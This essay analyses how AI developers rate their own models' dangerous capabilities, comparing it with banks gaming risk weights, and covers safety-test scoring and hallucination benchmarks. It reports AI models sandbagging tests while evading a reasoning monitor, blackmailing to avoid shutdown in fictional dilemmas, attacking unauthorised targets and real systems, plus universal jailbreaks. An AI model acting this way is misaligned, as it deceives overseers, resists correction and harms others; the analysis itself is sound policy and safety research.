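A low rating usually saves a company money, because the company can launch sooner and with fewer safeguards. Holden Karnofsky helped design Anthropic's original framework, which could have required the company to slow down if a model crossed a threshold. He said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable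 decisions under this pressure. A high rating may also have some commercial value, since it shows customers that the model is powerful.

The treatment of refusals can reverse a result by itself. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge that is hard to find in print, and OpenAI treats a score of 80% as a warning. Astra scored 63%. But the model had refused many of the questions, and OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers so that a model's caution doesn't hide what it knows. That raised the score to 90%. (The two percentages correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers.)

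In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should publish results from testing a model both with and without its safeguards. Tests without safeguards show what the model could do for someone who got around them, and tests with safeguards show whether they work. When they wrote, most companies reported only one of the two.

Developers also have a lot of discretion in setting pass marks. OpenAI compares models with human experts for a High rating in biology, but has less to base its marks on for a Critical rating. It said the marks for three new tests were difficult to set, and based them largely on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. In another test, a model predicts whether altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly. Astra scored 0.53 against a preliminary mark of 0.6, so a mark of 0.5 would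 have reversed the result. Astra fell well short of the marks on the three new tests.

Test results also depend on whether the model performs as well as it can. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. OpenAI did not report that Astra had deliberately done badly on a capability test without being told to, but the company concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to.

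### Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI decided on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for Astra. It told the public the next day, while it was still testing the model.

In the weeks that followed, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used web browser and told it to find a way to break in. They monitored it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents at once, and it built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it found a way for an ordinary user to take full control of a well-protected operating system, also within 12 hours.

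OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, but it could have argued for keeping the lower one. A model can meet the Critical definition by building attacks on "many" hardened critical systems without human help, and one browser and one operating system are arguably not many. (A model can also qualify by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.) OpenAI could also have cited results from Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models' hacking abilities. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

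The rating caused real disruption, though it is hard to separate from the disruption caused by the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says the two-week training pause began with the break-in, and the wider monitoring of Astra began with the possible Critical rating. The company also held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra until it had set stricter requirements, and restarted a large one on 28 August. When it confirmed the rating, OpenAI said it was limiting Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, and warned other customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

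Astra is therefore good evidence that developers don't always rate their models as low as they can, but it is weaker evidence about borderline cases. Astra's abilities were hard to miss, outside testers had seen many of them, and the break-in had already drawn attention to OpenAI's security. German banks understated risk most for borrowers who looked safe, where errors were hardest to see. If AI developers behave similarly, we should look for low ratings in areas where the tests are poor.

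### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI had only poor tests to rely on when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on cybersecurity. The model, released on 5 February 2026, was the first that the company treated as High in that area. It had passed all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says these results did not prove that the model met the definition of High, but OpenAI could not rule it out and chose the higher rating as a precaution.

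The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had not put in place the misalignment safeguards that its framework calls for before a model with that rating is widely used inside the company. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a breach could be illegal.

OpenAI replied that the complaint misread the framework. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were meant only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in substitute tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

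OpenAI's reading of the rule makes some sense, because a model that is good at hacking but soon loses track of its plan is less likely to escape or sabotage research. OpenAI had also been monitoring employees' use of its coding models for five months, and saw signs that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency to misbehave. But the company admitted that this monitoring checked actions only after they had happened and would not have been adequate as the safeguard in question.

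The critics have the stronger argument on autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for it. The system card describes the model's results as suggesting "improved long-horizon autonomy", and reports that a US government testing centre saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI assumed the model had High cyber ability because it couldn't rule that out, yet it assumed the model lacked autonomy even though it couldn't properly measure it. Because of the second assumption, OpenAI did not have to apply a set of safeguards that it had not finished building.

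OpenAI also published its interpretation in the safety report for the model that needed it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The California attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there appears to be no public ruling. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher.

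Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a party to this dispute, describes two other cases in which a developer decided that a rule did not apply or that new tests were not needed. The AI company xAI had published a commitment not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 72% of the time, on the grounds that the limit was not meant for coding models. In February 2026, Google updated a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its safety tests of the older model still applied, and later said that it had run additional ones.

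### Who does the grading at OpenAI

Outsiders disagree on whether OpenAI still has a separate team for this work. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed protections against them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the report and argued that no single team now had a complete view.

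"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said, adding that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story, and Constantin's outlet admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. Both sides accept that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

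This change, whatever its correct name, did not stop OpenAI from announcing Astra's possible Critical rating about a week later. It could matter more for risks that are not on the company's list. The three areas the spokesperson named are the three tracked categories in OpenAI's framework. If each has its own leader and nobody below Jain is responsible for other risks, a new kind of risk may be slower to get attention. This is only a possibility, because OpenAI has not published details of how it divides the work.

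### Classifying your own product under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, many more companies grade themselves. The Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A company that sells a system for one of these uses generally decides for itself whether the system is high-risk.

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts a system used in one of the listed areas from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person to assess. Software that puts job applications into a standard format might qualify, but software that ranks the applicants would not, because the exemption never covers systems that build profiles of people. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a company that uses the exemption must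 write down its reasons and register the system, and the authorities can later overrule it.

The categories leave companies plenty of room for interpretation. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) tried to classify AI systems used in business under the drafts of the law then being negotiated. It found that 18% were high-risk, 42% were low-risk and 40% could have been either, so the true high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases included systems for hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The sample contained 106 systems, according to appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024).

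The study did not consider the Article 6(3) exemption, which might have settled some unclear cases and created others. A later study, appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, assessed the riskiest product of each of 628 German AI startups and reached no conclusion about 69 of them, or 11%. About a quarter of the rest were high-risk. The two studies' samples and methods differ too much for a comparison to show that the law has become clearer.

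Researchers with no product to sell did the classifying in both studies, so the results show how much discretion companies have, but not whether they use it to avoid the heavier duties. Finding that out would require comparing companies' own classifications with independent ones for the same products.

The European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which were open for comment until 23 July 2026, give examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. Clear examples should help honest companies and make it harder for others to defend a convenient reading of the rules.

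### Why a wrong rating is hard to expose

A bank's estimate of a borrower's risk can eventually be checked against whether the borrower defaulted. Economists caught the German banks this way.

There is no agreed event that would later show whether a capability rating was right. OpenAI's High and Critical levels describe what a model could do or help someone do, and a model may have a dangerous ability for years without anyone using it to cause a disaster. Suppose developers wrongly gave low ratings to 20 dangerous models, each with a 2% chance of contributing to a severe attack in a given year. The chance of a year with no such attack would still be about two in three (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67).

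High ratings are hard to check for a different reason. If a developer rates a model Critical, adds strong safeguards and nothing terrible happens, the safeguards may have worked or the model may never have been that dangerous. A bank has less of this problem, because its estimate of a borrower usually has little effect on whether the borrower can repay.

Outsiders can instead repeat the tests, examine incidents or go back to older models with better methods. Each of these has produced some evidence.

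### What outsiders and later tests have found

Irregular's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex allow a comparison with two earlier models that OpenAI had rated below High in cybersecurity.

| Test | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rating | Below High | Below High | High |
| OpenAI: simulated network break-ins | 7 of 11 | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Irregular: attacks on networks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
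| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: avoiding detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

On OpenAI's test, GPT-5.3-Codex was clearly the strongest. On Irregular's, GPT-5.2-thinking did as well or better in every category, even though OpenAI had given it the lower rating. OpenAI may have rated the newer model too high, which it admitted was possible, or the older one too low. Irregular used different software to run GPT-5.2-thinking, so the comparison is less exact. Comparing two sets of test scores can reveal that the testers disagree, but not which of them is right.

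Developers and outside evaluators sometimes get similar results. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, wrote a virology test that both it and OpenAI gave to Astra. OpenAI got a score of 56%, or 63% with refusals counted as correct. SecureBio left out the refused questions and got 58%. All three scores are far above the 31% that OpenAI treats as a warning.

Developers also have to judge whether their safeguards are good enough, and an outside test of OpenAI's safeguards gave a more worrying result. OpenAI considered the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex sufficient partly because it expected people to have trouble finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer many forbidden requests. Testers in OpenAI's own campaign found six complete universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours, while Britain's AI Security Institute built one in about 10 hours. With up to 200 tries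 per request, the institute's jailbreak succeeded on 78% of a set of forbidden cybersecurity requests. OpenAI had other defences, such as tracking and banning suspicious accounts, so the jailbreak alone doesn't prove that its overall judgement was wrong. But finding one was easier than OpenAI expected. Before Astra's release, four private testing companies found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

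Retesting an older model can reveal problems that its original rating did not cover. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test with very hard hacking tasks and a planted target nearby that the model was not supposed to attack. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after the planted target in 56% of the tests. The company had previously rated the model High for its cyber abilities. The new test did not contradict that rating, because it measured the model's willingness to misuse those abilities.

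Incidents would be the closest equivalent to loan defaults if outsiders could count on hearing about them. German banks had to report defaults to a central register. But the Hugging Face break-in fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and OpenAI revealed its role voluntarily.

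## Training and selecting models for the tests that count

An AI developer can change the product being assessed, whereas a bank can lower its estimate of a borrower's risk but can do little to change the borrower. The developer can train a model until its score improves, or train several versions and release the one that scores best. The developer doesn't have to stretch a definition or report a false number, because the model does behave better in the test, though it may behave no better in situations the test leaves out.

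Most of the evidence for this comes from ordinary benchmarks that compare how much models know or how much people like them. The main evidence about safety comes from an Anthropic experiment on blackmail and sabotage.

### A theory of partial scoring

Wang and Huang apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about teachers and test scores to an AI agent. They assume that good work has several qualities, that an evaluation covers only some of them, that training on scores changes how the agent behaves, and that the agent's effort (in practice, computing power) is limited.

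The agent then acts as if it gave each quality a weight:

weight of a scored quality = λ × reward + (1 − λ) × true worth
weight of an unscored quality = (1 − λ) × true worth

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the score, rather than the designer's actual goal, drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how the agent behaves with and without an evaluation. This may be difficult because models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

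Their first proposition is that the agent will put too little effort into the unscored qualities, and that its work will be worse overall than the same effort could have produced. This happens because effort is limited and the score adds weight only to the qualities it measures.

Wang and Huang also define a distortion index, a quality's weight divided by its true worth. A developer could calculate the index before releasing a model by checking how strongly the scores used in training respond to each quality. All unscored qualities share the lowest value, 1 − λ.

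For example, suppose an assistant has 100 units of effort to divide among three equally valuable qualities, λ is 0.5, and each quality improves with the square root of the effort spent on it.

| Quality | True worth | Reward | Index | Ideal effort | Actual effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasing the user | 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 33 | 73 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 33 | 22 |
| Admitting doubt | 1 | None | 0.5 | 33 | 5 |

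The assistant almost stops admitting doubt, and the total value of its work falls by about 11%. Accuracy also suffers, even though the score overvalues it, because the score rewards pleasing the user much more. Wang and Huang state that a scored quality with an index above 1 always gets too much effort, but accuracy is a counterexample here. The index correctly identifies the qualities most at risk, but can be wrong about those in the middle.

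The theory fits the flattery in GPT-4o, which followed a change in how OpenAI scored answers during training. It doesn't apply if a test covers everything that matters, and the distortion is smaller if working on a scored quality also improves an unscored one. Wang and Huang ran no experiments, so the theory explains how the problem could arise but not how large it is.

### Why more tools leave more untested

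An agent with tools, such as a web browser or an email account, can go wrong in more ways. It might use each tool correctly but combine them badly, for instance by emailing a client a private document it found in a search. Wang and Huang therefore assume that each tool adds at least one quality to check, and that many pairs of tools add another.

Suppose every pair matters and a developer can afford five tests for each tool:

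| Tools | Pairs of tools | Qualities to check | Tests | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 55 | 50 | 91% |
| 20 | 190 | 210 | 100 | 48% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 5,050 | 500 | 10% |

Each new tool costs about the same to connect, but testing it with every existing tool costs more as the number of tools grows. The second proposition is that if spending on tests grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of tool pairs tested falls toward zero.

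Wang and Huang's conclusion that the agent's behaviour gets steadily worse as coverage falls is less well supported than the arithmetic. In their own theory, an agent with no scores would divide its effort perfectly, since only the true worth of each quality would influence it, so lower coverage is not always worse. Many of the pairs may also matter very little.

A developer could instead have a judge give the finished task one overall score. If that score reflected every quality fairly, it would cause no distortion. Wang and Huang object that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, but the agent in their theory already maximises a single total. In practice, however, it is hard to find a judge who notices everything. Wang and Huang suggest testing their prediction by giving the same model more tools and seeing whether its work gets worse on qualities that nobody scores.

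They also conjecture, without proof, that above some level of ability an agent would begin to spend effort making its work harder to assess, and that a more capable agent could then leave its designers worse off than a weaker one. Both conjectures depend on the assumption that evaluations cover less of an agent's work as it becomes more capable, which is plausible but much less certain than the assumptions behind the two propositions.

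### Scoring that rewards a guess

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they confidently state plausible falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of grading models encourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

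Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and a guess on any of the others has a 10% chance of being right. One model admits when it doesn't know, and the other always guesses.

| | Admits not knowing | Always guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 64 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 36 |
| Score with no penalty | 60 | 64 |
| Score if a wrong answer loses one point | 60 | 28 |

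Without a penalty for wrong answers, the model that gives 36 false answers wins. If a wrong answer loses *c* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *c* ÷ (1 + *c*). With a penalty of one point, that chance must be above 50%.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists several widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) and SWE-bench (programming).

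Hallucinations start before grading plays a role, when a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues show that this stage alone will produce some errors, even if the text contains no mistakes. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to invent at least 20% of birthdays after this first stage. Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, and the argument about grading is meant to explain why it often hasn't.

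Kalai, Nachum and colleagues think adding a specialised test for hallucination would not help much, because tests that reward guessing would outnumber it. In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in Nature, they propose changing existing tests so that the instructions state the penalty for a wrong answer. Testers could then see whether a model guesses less when the penalty is higher.

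### How often models guessed in autumn 2026

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual knowledge, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, that counts wrong guesses. It defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. A model that always said it didn't know would score 0%, and one that always guessed would score close to 100%.

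The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November ones from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Month | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | October | 50% |
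| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | 59% |

The differences between companies are hard to explain by grading alone. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all compete on much the same benchmarks, yet Google's models guess far less. The companies must also differ in how they train their models or in what they want from them.

A model can guess less often without giving fewer correct answers. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that, on an earlier version of the test, OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while the share of correct answers rose by 4 percentage points.

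Artificial Analysis also uses the benchmark in its main ranking, so a developer that wants to rank highly now has some reason to discourage guessing. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, correct answers on this test count for 10% of the ranking score and a low hallucination rate for another 5%. Of those 15 points, the honest model in the example would get 11 and the guesser 6.4.

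The penalty is small, though, for a company deciding where to put its effort. The rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which would lower OpenAI's score by less than half a point. The newer model still gained five points overall and took second place.

Models also do about equally well on the test's public and private questions, so developers don't seem to have simply trained them on the published ones. These results concern ordinary benchmarks, although a confident falsehood about medicine or law could hurt someone.

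### Training on cases like the test

Anthropic has trained models against a safety test and then checked whether the improvement carried over. In earlier research, AI models from several companies had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to stop this.

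The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of invented dilemmas much like those in the test. In every example, the AI declined to do the harmful thing. They then tried examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values. Finally, they switched to ordinary conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice.

The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training data is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

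| Training examples | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI declines | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last two kinds of training did equally well on these tests, but not on Anthropic's broader automated audit, which covered other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on giving advice did best of the models compared. Kutasov and colleagues call training on similar dilemmas risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

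Anthropic had already used the narrow approach on two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas. The test score made Sonnet 4.5 look safer than it was. Anthropic disclosed this itself, and nothing suggests it meant to mislead anyone.

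The original misbehaviour also seems to have come largely from a gap in training. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models used conversations in which the AI had no tools. That had worked for chatbots but did not carry over well to agents that could read email and take actions. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to the training conversations, behaviour on the dilemmas improved faster, even though the AI never needed the tools. This fits Wang and Huang's point that tools create situations that existing checks don't cover.

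### When training for a test does no harm

A reasonable objection is that training for a test is harmless if the skill carries over, just as practising for a driving test usually makes a learner a better driver. Kutasov and colleagues' results partly support this. Training on advice greatly improved the test score and also improved behaviour elsewhere. They also think it makes sense to train directly against a narrow fault, such as a particular jailbreak, because the test then covers nearly the whole problem.

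But the training that carried over and the training that didn't both brought the rate on the original test down to about 1%. The difference appeared only in an audit that neither kind of training had been designed to pass. A developer or regulator who relied on the original test would have had no reason to prefer one model to the other.

The broader training also used about one twenty-eighth as much text, so a developer who knew about it would have no reason to train narrowly. But finding it took a lot of work. Most of its benefit depended on having Claude rewrite the answers to follow Anthropic's written principles more closely, and without that step the rate was 19%. A company that cared only about the test could have stopped once narrow training got the rate to 1%.

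In Wang and Huang's terms, good broad training lowers λ, because the agent acts more on what its designers want and less on what raises its score. They argue that this helps most when tests cover little.

Even the broader result depends on Anthropic's own audit, which covers a limited number of failures. By May 2026, Anthropic had applied these methods to every production model since Opus 4.5. Mythos 5, a newer model, still attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, in circumstances that Anthropic's pre-release checks had not covered.

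### Publishing the best of several versions

A developer can also improve its score without further training by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site let a small group of companies test several models privately and submit only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the companies that benefited most in the period studied.

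Entering several models and keeping only the best score raises scores partly through luck. Suppose a company enters ten identical models, and chance typically moves each one's score up or down by about 10 points. Their average would be accurate, but the best of the ten would score about 15 points too high. The researchers ran a similar test on the real site and found that entering several identical models could bring an advantage.

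Real versions also differ from one another, so the gain can be larger. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the site's scale, a model with a 100-point lead would win about 64% of votes against the other model. Some of that gain may be genuine, because the company has found a version that voters like better. But voters may like it for the wrong reasons, as the people who tried the sycophantic version of GPT-4o did.

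The study covers Chatbot Arena, which measures popularity, so it does not show that companies select models this way on safety tests. Anthropic, for its part, passed over the better-behaved version of Mythos 5. But the same arithmetic would apply to a company that did select models by their safety scores. Suppose ten versions of a model each misbehave 5% of the time, and the company runs every version through 200 test cases. The version with the best score would, on average, misbehave in just under 3% of them. Publishing that figure would understate the model's true rate of misbehavior by almost half, even though every test result was accurate.

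## How far the comparison between banks and AI developers holds

Most of the evidence that scoring can steer a firm comes from banks. AI developers differ from banks in how a bad score affects them, how easily they can swap one risk for another, what else they want, who enforces their rules and how much data outsiders have about them. Some of these differences make steering less likely among AI developers, while others mainly make it harder to detect.

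### What it costs to cross a threshold

A bank's costs rise gradually with the risk it takes. Each extra $100 of company loans requires another $8 of capital. If shareholders expect to earn 10 percentage points more than lenders do, that capital costs the bank an extra 80 cents a year. An AI threshold puts little burden on a developer until a model reaches it, when the burden becomes large all at once. OpenAI's finding in August 2026 that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity gives a rough idea of the size of that burden.

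| Cost to OpenAI | Reported size | Did the threshold cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | About 20% of the computing it covers | Partly |
| Wait between the warning and the broad release | 27 days | Partly |
| Pause in reinforcement learning | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in came first |
| Computing used to investigate the break-in | $4 million to $15 million, by outside experts' estimates | No |

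OpenAI gave the 20% as a share of the inference (running a trained model) that it monitors, which is less than all of its computing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, overstates it as "a fifth of the machine, spent watching the machine". OpenAI also monitors the training and testing of its other capable models this way, so the Critical finding only extended the monitoring to Astra's remaining uses with tools. OpenAI says it won't bill customers for the extra computing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

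The delay may well have cost more than the monitoring. In an invented example, releasing a model would bring in an extra $5 million of profit a day, and the company spends $2 million a day on the computing it has to monitor. Waiting 27 days would cost $135 million, while monitoring would cost $10.8 million over the same period. The company wouldn't lose all $135 million, because some customers would sign up later.

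The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported on 8 August that OpenAI was delaying Astra's wider release. But OpenAI would have needed some of the 27 days for ordinary testing anyway, and security worries can delay a launch without a new rating. In late September, OpenAI pulled another release over such worries (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*), and GPT-6.1 looked likely to be late.

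Crossing a threshold therefore brings a one-time cost from the delay and a monitoring cost that rises with use, much as a bank's capital requirement rises with its lending. Neither cost grows as a model becomes more dangerous, unless the model reaches another threshold. A developer whose model is far from a threshold gains nothing from a small change in its score, whereas a bank at its minimum capital requirement gains from every loan it replaces with a bond. If thresholds steer developers, we should expect to see the effect in a few borderline cases rather than as the gradual drift that economists found in banks' portfolios.

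### Can a developer swap one ability for another?

A bank can sell loans and buy bonds within weeks. To do the equivalent, a developer facing a cybersecurity threshold would have to build a model that is poor at hacking and good at everything else.

The Beijing company Moonshot AI tried something like this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. Anyone can download the files needed to run and modify an open-weight model, and nobody can recall them afterwards. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

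According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving an earlier model, K3, much more training. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at hacking as this training increased, and traced the improvement to security material in the training text and security exercises in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

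| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The extra training raised the score by 57.2 percentage points with the security material and by 47.7 points without it, so most of the improvement did not depend on the material. Removing the material still doubled the model's failures, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%, an effect that percentage points understate near the top of a scale. Even so, a company that deliberately tried to hold back one ability ended up with a model far better at hacking than its predecessor.

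The released model was still strong at ordinary programming. It scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* credits reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields with "consistent gains in every domain".

Figures from NIST, the American standards agency, support the same conclusion. Across seven earlier models, scores on a standard programming benchmark correlated at 0.88 with scores on one hacking test and at 0.74 with scores on another.

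These abilities don't always improve at the same rate, though. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 lagged well behind the leading American models at exploiting security flaws. It suggests that distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, might explain the gap. The American government's science adviser has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. A developer might therefore be able to build a model unusually weak in one area, but Moonshot's result suggests that further training may remove the weakness.

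Scoring steers banks most clearly when they replace a scored risk with an unscored one. This comparison applies poorly to what AI models can do. If dangerous abilities rise together, untested ones will also rise without anyone choosing them, which is neglect rather than steering. The comparison applies better to safety effort, because a company can move engineers and computing power from one risk to another much as a bank moves money. A company can also change how a model behaves in one setting without changing its behaviour elsewhere, as Anthropic found when it trained models on dilemmas similar to its blackmail test.

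### Profit as a rival explanation

A bank's capital requirement can determine which of two assets is more profitable, especially when both have margins of only a percentage point or two. An AI developer's choices often depend more on what people like to use, as with the flattering version of GPT-4o and the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic released.

Tsoy explains how a developer could underinvest in safety even if no regime scored anything. In his model, several competing businesses, such as travel agencies, pay to use one developer's chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. A safer chatbot is worth more to the agencies, but the developer recovers only part of that value when it negotiates its fees, so it may invest too little. Although the model leaves out catastrophic risks, it is a reason not to treat low spending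 on an unscored harm as evidence that scoring caused the low spending.

Thresholds still matter when profits are high, however, because a test result that postpones a more profitable launch costs the company more. In the delay example, if the new model would earn $10 million a day instead of $5 million, a 27-day wait would cost up to $270 million. Rivals add to the pressure. The Next Web reported that when OpenAI paused some of its training, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

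Profit can explain why developers do little about unscored harms, and it also gives them a reason to want low ratings on scored ones.

### Rules that a company can rewrite

A bank can't change its own risk weights. It can lobby regulators or ask its supervisor to approve an internal model, but otherwise it has to change its assets or their labels. An AI developer can often change its own rules, as OpenAI was doing with its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. Constantin reports that OpenAI said the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

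A developer can also change its testing method. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) notes that the April 2025 version of the framework relied more on automated tests, to speed up product development. Automated tests may work well, but a bank would need its supervisor's approval for a comparable change.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers' voluntary commitments are often vague and rarely constrain them. California has since made large developers' published frameworks binding, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost at least four times that, if the experts who spoke to Fortune were right. A developer that considered only the fine would often find it cheaper to break its framework than to delay a launch by a month. Lawsuits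 and damage to their reputations may deter developers more than the fine does.

Weak enforcement makes AI developers less likely to shift their risks to where a rule doesn't measure them, because they can reinterpret the rule instead. When OpenAI read its framework as not requiring certain safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, it didn't have to build a different model. If binding laws replaced such frameworks, developers would be less able to reinterpret the rules and might start to shift their risks as banks do.

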